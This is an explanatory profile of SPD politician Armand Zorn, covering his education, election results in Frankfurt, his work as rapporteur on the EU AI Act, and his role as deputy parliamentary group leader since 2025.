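# Armand Zorn: career and work in the Bundestag

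## Education, early career and the Frankfurt seat, to 2021

Armand Zorn is a politician in the Social Democratic Party (SPD), Germany's main centre-left party. He was born in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in 1988 and moved to Halle in eastern Germany in 2000. After six years in management consulting, he entered the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in 2021 at the age of 33, winning a Frankfurt constituency from the centre-right Christian Democratic Union (CDU). In his first term he was one of two members who followed the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, for the SPD. He has been a deputy leader of the party's parliamentary group since May 2025.

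### How the Bundestag works

German voters cast two votes. The first, the constituency vote, is for a local candidate. In 2021 whoever came first in a constituency took its seat, even without a majority and however badly their party did elsewhere. The second, the list vote, is for a party's list of candidates in the state, and it determines how many seats each party gets overall. A party's constituency winners count towards its share, and the remaining seats go to candidates from the top of its list, so a candidate far down the list usually has to win the constituency to enter the Bundestag.

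A party's elected members form a parliamentary group (*Fraktion*), which chooses its leader and deputy leaders. The SPD's group had 206 members after the 2021 election, more than any other, and 104 of them were new, according to SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Die neue Fraktion im Bundestag* (2021), an issue of the group's magazine. Committees made up of members from the different groups do the detailed work on bills. Each group also has its own working groups, usually one for each committee, and names a rapporteur (*Berichterstatter*) to follow a particular bill or subject on its behalf.

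Zorn soon had seats on the Bundestag's finance and digital committees, and was also deputy spokesman of the SPD group's finance working group. *Brand New Parliament*, a page by Brand New Bundestag, an organisation that supported his campaign, distinguishes between posts in parliament and posts in the group.

### Education

The fullest account of Zorn's studies is his official biography on the Bundestag website, for which members supply their own details. After finishing school in Halle in 2007, he studied politics and history at Martin Luther University Halle-Wittenberg. He spent a year during the degree, in 2009 and 2010, at Sciences Po in Paris, where he studied European affairs with an emphasis on economics and earned the diploma of the international programme. He completed his bachelor's degree in 2012 with a thesis comparing regional economic integration in Europe and Africa.

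Zorn then took a master's degree in politics and public administration at the University of Konstanz in 2013 and 2014. He specialised in political economy and wrote his thesis on how internal armed conflicts affect economic performance. He next studied for a diploma in international economics, with a focus on finance, at the Bologna campus of SAIS, Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies. Alongside this, from 2014 to 2016, he studied business law at Halle and at the Southwest University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing, China. He earned a Master of Laws with a thesis on recent developments in the sovereign debt regime, the rules and practices that apply when states borrow and cannot repay.

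An outside source supports some of this. Kolkmann (2021), a lecturer at Halle, wrote that Zorn had studied political science there some years earlier and had just returned as a guest to talk to a seminar about the campaign.

Judging by their titles, the three theses all examine how political arrangements affect an economy. A trade bloc, a civil war and a debt regime each limit what a country can produce, sell or borrow. All three subjects are international and none concerns technology, so his training is much closer to the work of the finance committee than to that of the digital committee. In an interview with Marx and Pelz (2022), *African-born German MPs bring new perspectives to politics*, he named the debt ratios of African countries as one area where financial policy and global stability are connected.

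### Work before parliament

According to his Bundestag biography, Zorn gained professional experience between 2010 and 2015 at the federal finance ministry, the Bundestag, the European Commission's office for Hong Kong and Macao, and the French National Assembly in Paris. The biography gives no job titles or dates for the separate posts. He was a student for most of those years, so these were more likely internships and short contracts than the start of a civil-service career.

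About a year after the election, Zorn told the Frankfurt magazine Top Magazin that he had done a Bundestag internship with Daniel Bahr, then health minister and a member of the liberal Free Democrats (FDP). He had also worked for a few months for Kristina Schröder, the CDU's family minister. He said some people in his own party did not understand the second choice, but he had wanted to learn how the country was dealing with an ageing population.

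In 2015 he moved to Frankfurt and joined the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), where he stayed until 2021. He advised companies on digital transformation, risk management and legal compliance. *Armand Zorn, MdB*, a profile by Initiative Jugendparlament, a youth-participation group that he advises, mentions only compliance and digital transformation. This was the first job in his career to involve digital technology, and he came to it through risk and compliance rather than as a programmer or founder. The biographies name no clients or projects, so it is unclear how senior he became or how technical the work was.

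From May to September 2021 Zorn was an adviser and project leader at GIZ, the German government's development agency. His task was to help introduce sustainable ways of doing business using new technology. He campaigned that summer while he held the job, which ended with his election.

Other biographies differ from the official one in small ways, mostly concerning the years before 2015, for which the official entry is vaguest. The OECD's *Armand Zorn*, a profile for its network of parliamentarians, dates his early posts from 2012 instead of 2010, omits the Bundestag from them, and combines PwC and GIZ into one period from 2015 to 2021. It gives his birthday as 17 July, while the German American Conference's *Armand Zorn*, a speaker's profile, gives 18 July. Marx and Pelz include Oxford among the places he went after Halle, but the official biography lists no Oxford course or job. The OECD's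 text, like the Bundestag's, came from Zorn, so it cannot serve as an independent check.

### The SPD and the candidacy

Zorn had been politically active since 2009, according to Marx and Pelz, and joined the SPD in 2011. He told the magazine of the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion that he had compared the parties' programmes and concluded that the Social Democrats were the best place to fight for equal opportunity. He said he had met many people who worked at least as hard as he did but had not got as far because they lacked the same chances. In The African Courier's *Germany*, a set of profiles of newly elected members, he credited the support of his parents and of society for his own rise.

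The only local office that the city or his published biographies attribute to Zorn is a party post, a seat on the governing board of the Frankfurt SPD. The German American Conference profile dates the seat to 2019. *Bundestagswahl 2021 in Frankfurt am Main* (2021), the city government's analysis of the election, lists him as a board member of the SPD's *Unterbezirk* (sub-district), the party's organisation in the city, which is evidently the same post. The Bundestag's entry lists no seat on the city council and no earlier mandate.

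Some of the other newcomers who took seats from the CDU that year had more experience in local politics than Zorn. Isabel Cademartori in Mannheim was already deputy leader of her group on the city council, and Herbert Wollmann in the Altmark, a rural district of Saxony-Anhalt, led his group on the council in Stendal. Zorn's background was closer to that of Verena Hubertz, who had founded a company in Berlin before returning home to Trier to run for the Bundestag.

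Zorn beat two rivals for the SPD candidacy, according to Top Magazin. The Bundeswahlleiterin, Germany's federal returning officer, lists him at number 23 on the SPD's state list for Hesse, a position the magazine called hopeless. Brand New Bundestag, an initiative of civil-society activists, gave money and logistical support to Zorn and ten other first-time candidates in 2021, according to DW's *The most diverse Bundestag yet gets ready to work* (2021). Three of the 11 won seats, but only Zorn did so by winning a constituency. Brand New Bundestag said it chose him for his life story and his skills in digital and economic policy.

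### The campaign

The constituency of Frankfurt am Main I, number 182 in 2021, covers the western half of the city, or 23 of its 46 districts, according to Stadt Frankfurt am Main's *Bundestagswahlkreis 182* (2021). It includes the old town, the area around the main station, the well-off Westend and, at the far edge, former industrial suburbs such as Sindlingen. The CDU had held it since 2009.

Zorn campaigned door to door and told DW that voters had asked more about his knowledge of digitisation, business and finance, and about what he could get done, than about the colour of his skin. He also campaigned at the city's drinks kiosks and in the western districts where the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) was strong. He told Top Magazin that many people there were surprised to see a politician at all, and that quite a few had once been regular SPD voters. In that interview, a year after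 the vote, he spoke about social mobility, further training for people whose jobs disappear, and a welfare state strong enough to carry the country through economic change. Because of its timing, the interview is better evidence of his outlook than of his campaign promises.

The AfD's share of constituency votes fell by 3.5 percentage points in Zorn's half of the city and by 3.0 points in the other half, where he was not a candidate. This small difference gives little support to the magazine's conclusion that his visits to AfD districts worked.

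### The 2021 result

Zorn won the seat on 26 September 2021 with 41,604 constituency votes, 10,441 more than Axel Kaufmann of the CDU. The SPD came second in list votes, 1,323 behind the Greens. The figures below are the preliminary official results, which the city of Frankfurt am Main published two days later.

| Party (candidate) | Constituency votes | List votes | Candidate compared with list |
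|---|---|---|---|
| SPD (Armand Zorn) | 41,604 (29.0%) | 32,498 (22.6%) | +9,106 |
| CDU (Axel Kaufmann) | 31,163 (21.7%) | 25,915 (18.0%) | +5,248 |
| Greens (Deborah Düring) | 26,922 (18.8%) | 33,821 (23.5%) | −6,899 |
| FDP (Frank Maiwald) | 16,369 (11.4%) | 21,361 (14.9%) | −4,992 |
| The Left (Janine Wissler) | 12,562 (8.8%) | 10,384 (7.2%) | +2,178 |
| AfD (Patrick Schenk) | 7,909 (5.5%) | 7,846 (5.5%) | +63 |

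Both results are possible because each voter has two separate votes and may give one to the Greens' list and the other to the SPD's candidate. Thousands of people in Frankfurt must have split their votes in this or a similar way. A further 7,357 list votes went to small parties that had no candidate in the constituency, so those voters had to choose a candidate from another party or leave their first vote unused. The totals are net figures, so they don't show how many of Zorn's extra 9,106 votes came from Green supporters.

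Zorn's share of the constituency vote was 6.4 points higher than the SPD's list share, but the previous election suggests that this gap was not due to his personal appeal. In 2017 the SPD's candidate, Oliver Strank, took 27.1% of constituency votes while the party's list took 20.8%, a gap of 6.3 points. Strank lost to the CDU's Matthias Zimmer, who had 30.5%. In 2021 Zimmer was no longer the candidate, and the CDU's share fell by 8.8 points while the SPD's rose by 1.9. If the CDU's new candidate, Kaufmann, had held Zimmer's share, Zorn would have come second with his 29.0%.

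Tactical voting is a likely reason for the steady gap. The SPD had been the CDU's nearest rival in the constituency, so voters on the left who wanted the CDU out had reason to back the SPD's candidate. Candidates can matter too. In the other half of Frankfurt, the Greens had come third in 2017, yet Omid Nouripour, their foreign-policy spokesman and a member of the Bundestag since 2006, won with 5,860 more votes than his party's list. In Zorn's constituency the Greens ran Düring, a student and spokeswoman of their youth wing in Hesse. A better-known Green might have reduced his lead.

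According to the Bundeswahlleiterin's *Bundestag election 2021*, the SPD won 14 of the 22 constituencies in Hesse that day, and only one of the 14 winners had a smaller share of the vote than Zorn. He entered parliament with about 30% of the vote, which gave him a comfortable lead because the other candidates split the rest.

The coalition talks between the SPD, the Greens and the FDP then gave Zorn a first chance to work on policy. He contributed to the discussions on a strategy for air transport, a subject of interest to Frankfurt because it has Germany's largest airport. He told the magazine of the SPD's parliamentary group that he felt the negotiators had taken his suggestions seriously.

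## First term: finance, digital affairs and the AI Act, 2021 to 2025

Zorn sat on the finance and digital committees in his first term. As the SPD group's deputy spokesman on finance, he would work on banking and financial-market regulation, according to Top Magazin Frankfurt. He welcomed the chance to promote Frankfurt as a financial centre, which he described as a regional, national and international matter.

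Zorn's subjects included monetary policy. When the European Central Bank in Frankfurt cut its key interest rates by 0.25 percentage points in June 2024, he responded as rapporteur in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Zinssenkung setzt wichtigen Impuls für Wachstum und Investitionen* (2024). He argued that the cut was the right step because inflation had stabilised, while high interest rates, a weak economy and geopolitical uncertainty had held back investment. He could only comment on the decision, since the bank sets its rates independently of the Bundestag.

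Zorn's two committees shared several members. In spring 2024, four of the SPD's ten full members on the digital committee also sat on the finance committee, according to the lists in the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 88. Sitzung* (2024) and *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024). One was Parsa Marvi, the group's rapporteur on the AI Act alongside Zorn.

### How the AI Act works

The AI Act is mainly a product-safety law, and its duties increase with the risk of each use of AI. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, in which an authority records how citizens behave and penalises conduct it considers undesirable. Systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring are classed as high-risk and must pass a conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body checks them against the Act's requirements. Most other systems face few duties or none. Separate rules apply to general-purpose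 models, the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with stricter duties for the most powerful ones, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk".

The European Commission presented its draft of the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators added the rules on large language models later. The Council, which represents the national governments, and the European Parliament had to agree on the text. After each had settled its own position, their negotiators met the Commission in three-way talks, known as the trilogue, and reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament passed the final text in March 2024, the Council followed in May, and the Act came into force in August. The bans were to apply after six months, the rules for general-purpose models after a year and most of the rest after two years, though the EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026.

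The Bundestag had no vote on the Act, but its members could try to influence the German government, which had a vote in the Council. Zorn described influencing the government as his group's approach in a committee meeting recorded in the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023). He and Marvi could do this through hearings, questions to ministries and public statements.

### Demands before the final talks

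At first Marvi made the more specific demands. In September 2022 the Czech Republic, which then chaired the Council, proposed a looser classification of high-risk systems, and the German government objected. Marvi supported the government in the SPD parliamentary group's *KI-Regulierung als Chance für Vertrauen und Wettbewerb* (2022), warning that the proposal would give providers of risky systems a back door. He also called for an independent conformity assessment of high-risk systems.

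In the same press release, Zorn discussed a public hearing on the Act held that day. He said the group had concentrated on checks of AI systems, European competitiveness, and the rights of workers and consumers. He called regulation an important opportunity to build European values into AI and so create public trust in it. He did not yet link these broad themes to particular rules.

He was more specific by January 2023, when the group had agreed on twelve points for the negotiations. In SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Verordnung* (2023), a release of 18 January, Zorn called for transparency and labelling duties, independent checks and a wider high-risk category, and said the Council's position fell short on these points. He argued that legal certainty would make German business more competitive, and that regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings for trying out new systems, would especially benefit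 small firms and start-ups. In the same release, Marvi ruled out social scoring, emotion recognition and biometric recognition in public places, and wanted to keep the draft's broad definition of AI.

Zorn explained his reasoning more fully in an interview on 2 June 2023, published in Meinungsbarometer.info's *Wie gut kann die EU KI regulieren?* (2023), a collection of expert views on the planned law. He liked the risk-based approach because, by his estimate, about 85% of AI applications would face little or no regulation. He based this on the Commission's expectation that 5% to 15% would count as high-risk.

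He wanted the high-risk category to include the workplace, where software helps recruiters choose applicants and managers assess staff. He said such systems reproduce the patterns in their training data and so could perpetuate the discrimination that women and people of colour have historically faced in the labour market. He also wanted labelling to be mandatory for every high-risk application, since people often don't know that an AI system is making a decision about them.

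Zorn worried most about the exceptions for security agencies. The draft at the time would have let them use biometric recognition in border protection and migration. He thought this could harm refugees, especially in countries such as Hungary, where he considered democracy less secure, and he wanted negotiators to correct it.

Asked whether the Act would slow down start-ups, Zorn said he had often heard this, mostly from established companies and Big Tech, and thought the risk was small. He argued that clear rules would help small firms most, because they cannot afford large legal departments to guide them through uncertainty. He also expected public trust to lead to wider use of AI, and companies around the world that wanted to sell in Europe to follow the EU's standard.

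Marlies Temper, who directs data-science courses at the St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences in Austria, drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact in her contribution to the debate. Young companies often cannot pay for legal advice and compliance, so she expected the costs and the fear of fines to be a serious obstacle for them. She also thought the drafts defined their terms too broadly.

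Which of them was right depended largely on how clear the rules would be, and a year later they were still far from clear. Robert Kilian, head of the AI testing company CertifAI, told the digital committee in May 2024 that companies had no experience with the new conformity assessments. European standards bodies had not yet finished the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German start-up association told the same hearing that founders in the association's study were also worried, especially about extra bureaucracy. Zorn had a reasonable argument for legal certainty, but he was wrong to suggest that the objection came mainly from large companies.

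On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position, and both rapporteurs commented in another SPD-Bundestagsfraktion release, also titled *KI-Verordnung* (2023). Marvi praised Parliament for its stand against surveillance and its rules on generative AI. Zorn said negotiators in the upcoming trilogue must not weaken what Parliament had achieved, above all the bans on systems that seriously threatened fundamental and personal rights.

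He also warned of a large gap in the conformity assessment of high-risk systems. Under the original proposals, he said, companies would check their own AI and could certify it as safe. For Germany, he wanted early decisions on a national supervisory authority, industrial standards and a public register of the AI used in public administration.

### Biometric identification and the trilogue

Biometric identification means recognising people by physical features such as the face, the voice or the way they walk. During the trilogue the German government wanted to ban its use in real time, as people pass a camera, but allow the police to search recordings afterwards. Anke Domscheit-Berg of The Left challenged this distinction in the digital committee on 15 November 2023, asking how much later a search had to take place to count as retrospective. Malte Büttner, a justice ministry official, answered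 that identification was no longer real-time once the recording was complete. She replied that this could be one second later.

In the second round, Zorn said he had prepared quite different questions, but the exchange had made him suspicious. He asked how the law could clearly separate the two kinds of identification. Anna Christmann, the economy ministry's commissioner for the digital economy, said a retrospective search needed a specific reason, such as a particular criminal investigation. Zorn accepted this as one criterion and asked whether there would also be a technical distinction and whether a judge would have to authorise the search.

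Büttner said the Act's introductory clauses would define real time more precisely, so that software treating each frame as a finished recording would still count as real-time identification. Zorn told him he had not answered the question. Christmann then repeated that Germany wanted a clear distinction. Neither Büttner nor Christmann, who both represented a government led by Zorn's own party, said whether a judge would have to approve a search.

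Domscheit-Berg also objected that even a search for one suspect means scanning everyone in the footage, a point she said more than 30 non-governmental organisations had made in an open letter. If cameras record every demonstration and market square, police looking for a known offender the next day will also scan people who have done nothing wrong. Requiring a specific reason limits when the police may search, but not how many faces the software examines. The judge's order Zorn had asked about would have had the same limitation. It would have put an independent check on each search without removing the incentive to store the recordings.

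In the same meeting, Zorn said that the SPD would reject a CDU/CSU motion on Germany's negotiating position because the motion did not go far enough. The Left also opposed it, partly because it would have removed systems for job advertisements from the high-risk category.

### The deal and the German vote

The negotiators reached agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023. Zorn and Marvi responded with a joint statement, SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Europäischer Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz verabschiedet* (2023). They wanted one strong authority to pool the necessary expertise, and warned against scattering responsibility among many bodies. They said experience with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, showed that Germany had to discuss supervision early.

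They were glad that generative AI would not automatically count as high-risk, and that the deal gave clear responsibilities to each company in the chain from developer to user. They also welcomed the negotiators' decision to adopt stricter rules for models with systemic risk and drop voluntary commitments for developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products.

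On this last point, the two rapporteurs welcomed more than their own government had asked for. Christmann had told the digital committee in November that the government wanted transparency and some basic information from model developers, and that the main part of the Act should cover applications. Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU had cited press reports that Germany was working with France against tougher rules for foundation models. He was worried about dependence on foreign suppliers. By his figures, 73% of large models came from the United States and 15% from China, and he wanted rules that would allow more to come from Europe.

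The rapporteurs regretted that the deal did not ban real-time biometric identification, but they took some comfort from the limits Parliament had secured, which they thought at least ruled out mass surveillance. The police could use the technology only for a limited time and in a limited place, to search for victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to avert a terrorist threat.

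In January 2024 it was unclear whether Germany would vote for the AI Act deal. The KI Bundesverband, the main association of German AI companies, with about 450 members, criticised parts of the text in a statement on 26 January, in particular its definition of AI (KI Bundesverband, 2024). But it thought rejection could do more damage, because the European elections and the formation of a new Commission could leave companies in uncertainty for months. It also argued that the surveillance of public places was a question of security policy and belonged in a separate debate.

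On 2 February, the day the member states voted on the AI Act, Zorn and Marvi called for its approval in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* (2024). They were relieved that the government now supported the Act as a whole. They wrote that it would be disastrous to abandon years of negotiation, despite the compromises in the text, because people needed protection from discrimination, surveillance and manipulation, and companies needed legal certainty. They agreed with the industry that failure would be harmful but disagreed about what the law should contain. A year earlier, Marvi had wanted to keep the broad definition of AI, and both still wanted stronger limits on biometric surveillance.

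### What the adopted Act gave them

The digital committee held a public hearing on the final text on 15 May 2024, with eight experts and an official from the Commission. The Bundestag published their evidence in full, and it shows how far the text met the rapporteurs' main demands.

| Demand | Who made it | Result in the adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks of high-risk systems | Marvi, September 2022; Zorn, January 2023 | Largely unmet: providers can do the assessment in-house |
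| No weakening of Parliament's bans | Zorn, June 2023 | Partly met: the ban on real-time biometric identification has exceptions |
| Hiring in the high-risk category | Zorn, June 2023 | Met |
| Transparency about AI decisions | Zorn, January and June 2023 | At least partly met: consumers gain a right to an explanation |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Zorn, January 2023 | Met |
| A national supervisory authority | Zorn, June 2023 | Met, but each state chooses its own structure |
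| A register of AI in public administration | Zorn, June 2023 | Unmet: the EU database covers only high-risk systems |

The rapporteurs welcomed the rules on generative AI and on models with systemic risk in their statements after others had drafted them, so the table does not list these rules as demands. Some listed demands, such as the national authority, were already part of the plan or needed a decision in Germany, so "met" in the last column does not mean that the rapporteurs caused the result.

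Their clearest defeat was on conformity assessment. Kilian told the committee that companies could carry out the procedure in-house, which Zorn had warned about. David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law in Speyer, said the Act at the time required a formal assessment by an outside body in hardly any cases. He expected most of the work to fall to market surveillance, in which public authorities monitor products on sale. Such monitoring is a safeguard, but it can come too late for someone whom a faulty hiring system has already rejected.

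Self-assessment does have an advantage for the small firms Zorn was concerned about, because start-ups have little time or money for outside audits. In these statements, he did not explain how he would reconcile independent checks with low costs for start-ups, although he had worked on problems of this kind for years as a compliance consultant.

The Act bans public authorities from using real-time biometric identification in public places, but member states can pass laws that allow exceptions within set limits. Retrospective identification is generally legal but counts as high-risk, and member states can impose stricter rules on it. They can also decide how to regulate private companies' use of biometric identification. The rapporteurs had wanted a general ban without exceptions.

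Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, told the hearing that this was not enough. He saw no sensible difference between real-time and retrospective identification. He argued that both intimidate people who want to attend a demonstration, both can discriminate, and the Act does not define how much time must pass between recording and search. He said retrospective analysis can even be more intrusive, because it lets the authorities compile profiles of people's behaviour and encourages them to keep recordings for longer. He wanted Germany to ban both kinds of identification without exception.

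The rapporteurs had already promised in February to use the freedom the Act left to member states to improve protection against biometric identification and protection at work. Industry disputed how far Germany should use that freedom. Büttner-Thiel wanted Germany to add as little as possible, because most founders aim for the whole European market from the start and different national rules get in their way.

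Kilian Groß, the Commission's official, explained that member states may restrict how people use AI where the Act leaves room for this, but may not add requirements for the product itself. This answers part of her objection, because a start-up could sell the same hiring software in Germany and France. However, its German customers might have to follow stricter rules when using the software, which could still make it harder to sell.

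Opinions on supervision divided along different lines. Büttner-Thiel, like the rapporteurs, feared slow and contradictory decisions if many authorities shared the work. Patrick Glauner, a professor of artificial intelligence in Deggendorf, doubted that one authority could deal with everything from farming to mechanical engineering, and wanted the existing specialist bodies to build up their knowledge of AI. He thought the Act was unnecessary because other laws already covered AI, and he still found its definition of AI vague. The next parliament had to choose a German authority.

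At the hearing, Zorn asked Oliver Suchy of the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) what legislators could do about employees' say in the introduction of AI and about assessing its effects on a workplace. Suchy said employers often involved staff only after they had made the decision. He recommended bringing together management, IT, personnel departments and the affected employees before that decision, and grading systems by how sensitive their use was. Image recognition on a production line, he said, needed less scrutiny than software in a personnel department. The DGB was still working on how to put this into law.

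He then asked Groß about the AI Office, the Commission's new unit for supervising general-purpose models, and mentioned rumours that France had already secured certain posts there. Groß said the office would have around 100 staff and that recruitment was just beginning. The new structure was due that summer, and he expected all staff to be in place by the end of 2025.

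## Deputy group leader since May 2025

### The 2025 election

Germany voted on 23 February 2025, seven months early, after the coalition of the SPD, the Greens and the FDP collapsed. Zorn lost Frankfurt am Main I by 400 votes to Yannick Schwander of the CDU, but returned to the Bundestag through the SPD's list in Hesse. Schwander did not get a seat, so the constituency has had no directly elected member since.

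The table shows the Bundeswahlleiterin's results for the six largest parties, as *Frankfurt am Main I*, an encyclopaedia article on the constituency, gives them.

| Party (candidate) | Constituency votes | List votes | Candidate compared with list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU (Yannick Schwander) | 41,232 (26.0%) | 37,384 (23.5%) | +3,848 |
| SPD (Armand Zorn) | 40,832 (25.7%) | 27,190 (17.1%) | +13,642 |
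| Greens (Deborah Düring) | 25,758 (16.2%) | 28,697 (18.0%) | −2,939 |
| The Left (Janine Wissler) | 20,329 (12.8%) | 24,476 (15.4%) | −4,147 |
| AfD (Jörn Bauer) | 17,067 (10.8%) | 17,092 (10.7%) | −25 |
| FDP (Frank Maiwald) | 7,418 (4.7%) | 10,541 (6.6%) | −3,123 |

Up to 2021, a party that won more constituencies than its share of list votes justified kept all those seats, and the other parties received extra seats to restore the balance. The Bundestag had grown to 736 members by 2021 as a result. In 2023 the governing coalition, led by the SPD, fixed the number at 630 and ended the guarantee of a seat for constituency winners. A party now gets only the seats its list votes entitle it to in each state. These go first to its constituency winners, in order of their share of the vote, and if there are more winners than seats, those with the lowest shares do not enter the Bundestag through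 their constituencies.

This happened to the CDU in Hesse, where Schwander's 26.0% was too low, and he was one of 23 constituency winners in Germany who did not get a seat. The runner-up does not receive the seat in such a case, so Zorn needed a place on the list, as he would have under the old rules. The SPD must have placed him much higher than in 2021, when he was number 23.

Zorn received only 772 fewer votes than in 2021, but turnout rose and the CDU's candidate gained about 10,000. His share was 8.6 points above the SPD's list share, compared with 6.4 points in 2021 and 6.3 for his predecessor as candidate in 2017. The wider gap is the first sign in the figures that he may attract some votes of his own, though tactical voting could also explain it. Wissler ran ahead of The Left's list in 2021 but fell well behind it in 2025, so some of her party's new supporters probably gave Zorn their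 constituency vote to stop the CDU.

### The vote of 7 May 2025

The SPD's parliamentary group shrank from 206 members to 120, and the party became the junior partner of the CDU/CSU under Chancellor Friedrich Merz. On 7 May 2025, the day after Merz took office, the group elected six deputy leaders. The group's published results, *Wahl des Geschäftsführenden Vorstandes* (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, 2025), record 117 votes cast.

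| Deputy group leader | Yes votes | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Armand Zorn | 104 | Economy, energy, tourism, digital affairs and state modernisation, transport |
| Dagmar Schmidt | 102 | Labour and social affairs, health, education, family, women |
| Sonja Eichwede | 101 | Home affairs, law, consumer protection, scrutiny of elections, immunity, petitions, sport |
| Esra Limbacher | 92 | Housing and construction, agriculture, environment and climate |
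| Wiebke Esdar | 86 | Budget, finance, culture and media, research |
| Siemtje Möller | 85 | Foreign affairs, defence, development, human rights, Europe |

Zorn had the best result of the six, with 89% of the votes cast. After one term in parliament, he had very few opponents in the group. Each deputy had a separate portfolio, so they were not competing with one another. The differences of two or three votes between Zorn, Schmidt and Eichwede mean little, but the gap of almost 20 votes to Esdar and Möller is more substantial.

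As deputy group leader, Zorn kept digital policy as one of several subjects, but finance, one of his two main fields in the first term, went to Esdar. He also took on energy and transport, two large fields in which he had done little visible work apart from contributing to the air-transport talks in 2021.

### What a deputy group leader does

A deputy group leader ranks between the leader of the parliamentary group and its working groups. According to taz, the leader in 2025 was Matthias Miersch. A deputy coordinates the working groups in his fields, negotiates with the coalition partner when those groups cannot settle a disagreement themselves, and speaks publicly for the parliamentary group on these subjects.

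Ministers direct officials, draft bills and bring them to the cabinet, but Zorn has no ministry and can change or delay a bill only by persuading other members. The CDU filled the ministries for the economy and energy, digital affairs and transport in 2025, so most of the ministers he deals with are from the other side of the coalition.

The post also differs from those of committee chair and spokesperson. A committee chair runs the meetings for all the groups, and Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU chairs the digital committee. A spokesperson handles one field for a single group. Johannes Schätzl is the SPD's spokesman on digital policy, and below him are the rapporteurs, the role Zorn once had for the AI Act. The SPD's speakers in a debate on AI will therefore usually be Schätzl and the rapporteurs, so Zorn's absence from the list of speakers is weak evidence that he lacks interest in a bill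 or influence on it.

In a letter of 11 June, *Glückwunsch zur Wahl als stellv. Fraktionsvorsitzender der SPD-Bundestagsfraktion*, Martin Bentele (2025) congratulated Zorn and addressed him as the person in charge of energy policy for the SPD. Bentele, who represented the wood-pellet industry, wanted the government to leave the heating law and the subsidies for new heating systems largely alone. He was pleased to have read in Tagesspiegel Background, a specialist news service, that Zorn also supported keeping the law. This would have been a notable position, since the coalition agreement had promised to abolish the law, but the letter is a second-hand account from someone with an interest in the matter. Bentele also invited Zorn to visit a pellet heating system in his Frankfurt constituency.

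### The electricity tax

Zorn's first big public dispute in the post was about electricity prices. In their coalition agreement, the governing parties had promised to cut the electricity tax to the European minimum for everyone. The tax adds about two cents to each kilowatt hour, so a household using 3,500 kilowatt hours a year would save almost €70 before VAT. But in its budget plans, the government limited the lasting cut to industry, farming and forestry because of the cost. In early July 2025 the coalition committee, where the leaders of the governing parties settle disputes, failed to agree on immediate relief for everyone else.

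Carsten Linnemann, the CDU's general secretary, and Hendrik Wüst, the CDU premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, publicly called for relief for consumers. This was in line with the coalition agreement, which had promised a cut for households too, but only businesses were now benefiting.

Zorn replied in an interview with the newspaper Tagesspiegel, which osna.fm's *Union Under Fire Zorn Demands Cooperation* summarised in English. He told CDU and CSU politicians to stop questioning the committee's decisions in public, and said there was nothing to gain from outdoing each other with demands in the press. He rejected the idea that the CDU/CSU cared more about consumers than the SPD did. "Press releases are quick to make," he said, but the solutions were what mattered. He confirmed that the committee had discussed ways to give full relief at once but had not reached agreement. He said consumers and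 smaller companies would get their tax cut before the next election and that it should come as quickly as possible, but he gave no date.

Zorn's reply mostly addressed the critics' behaviour. He did not explain in the interview why industry should come first, and the government had until 2029 to keep his promise. He was also defending his own side, since the finance minister responsible for the budget, Lars Klingbeil, was a leader of the SPD. Still, he had publicly committed the group to a tax cut for households, and critics could hold it to that.

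Zorn publicly opposed a plan by the SPD's coalition partner when the CDU's economy minister, Katherina Reiche, sought to cut subsidies for small solar installations. According to osna.fm's *SPD Fights Back Against Reiche's Planned Solar Subsidy Reductions*, he told the Rheinische Post that the draft was a "leaked, outdated internal document" and that rooftop solar had a future everywhere in the country. He singled out Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg, where many homeowners use it to modernise their houses and reduce their bills.

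His conduct is defensible because the two cases differ. The coalition's leaders had already agreed on a compromise over the tax, while Reiche's draft was a minister's proposal that the SPD had not accepted. But he was willing to use the press when it helped his group's position.

### Germany's law to carry out the AI Act

Germany should have named its authorities for the AI Act by August 2025, but the cabinet did not approve a draft of the necessary law until February 2026. According to heise online's *AI Act*, the collapse of the old coalition and the new elections delayed the law.

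The law gives the leading role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecommunications, post and railways. According to KI Bundesverband's *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026), a summary of the draft for companies, existing specialised regulators would also supervise AI in their fields, so the financial regulator BaFin would be responsible for AI in finance. In areas such as education and social services, 16 state authorities would be in charge. If a company asked to test an AI system under real conditions and got no reply within 30 days, it would have permission to go ahead.

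The Bundesnetzagentur also runs a regulatory sandbox, a central complaints office and a centre that advises companies and coordinates the other authorities. Karsten Wildberger, the minister for digital affairs, defended this structure when he introduced the bill in the Bundestag on 20 March. In *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (Wildberger, 2026), he said the government had deliberately avoided creating a new "super-authority" for AI. He added that companies would keep dealing with the regulators they knew, and that the constitution restricted how far the federal government could centralise the work.

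Other parties criticized the plan for different reasons, according to the record of the debate, Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 66. Sitzung* (2026). Franziska Brantner of the Greens predicted 16 versions of the same law in 16 states and a repeat of Germany's trouble with data-protection rules. Robin Jünger of the AfD objected to the cost, which he put at over €13 million a year for the federal government and €33 million for the states. Carolin Wagner, who spoke for the SPD, noted that the cabinet had divided responsibility for high-risk systems among more bodies than an earlier ministry draft had. She said her group would look at this closely because supervision needed clear structures.

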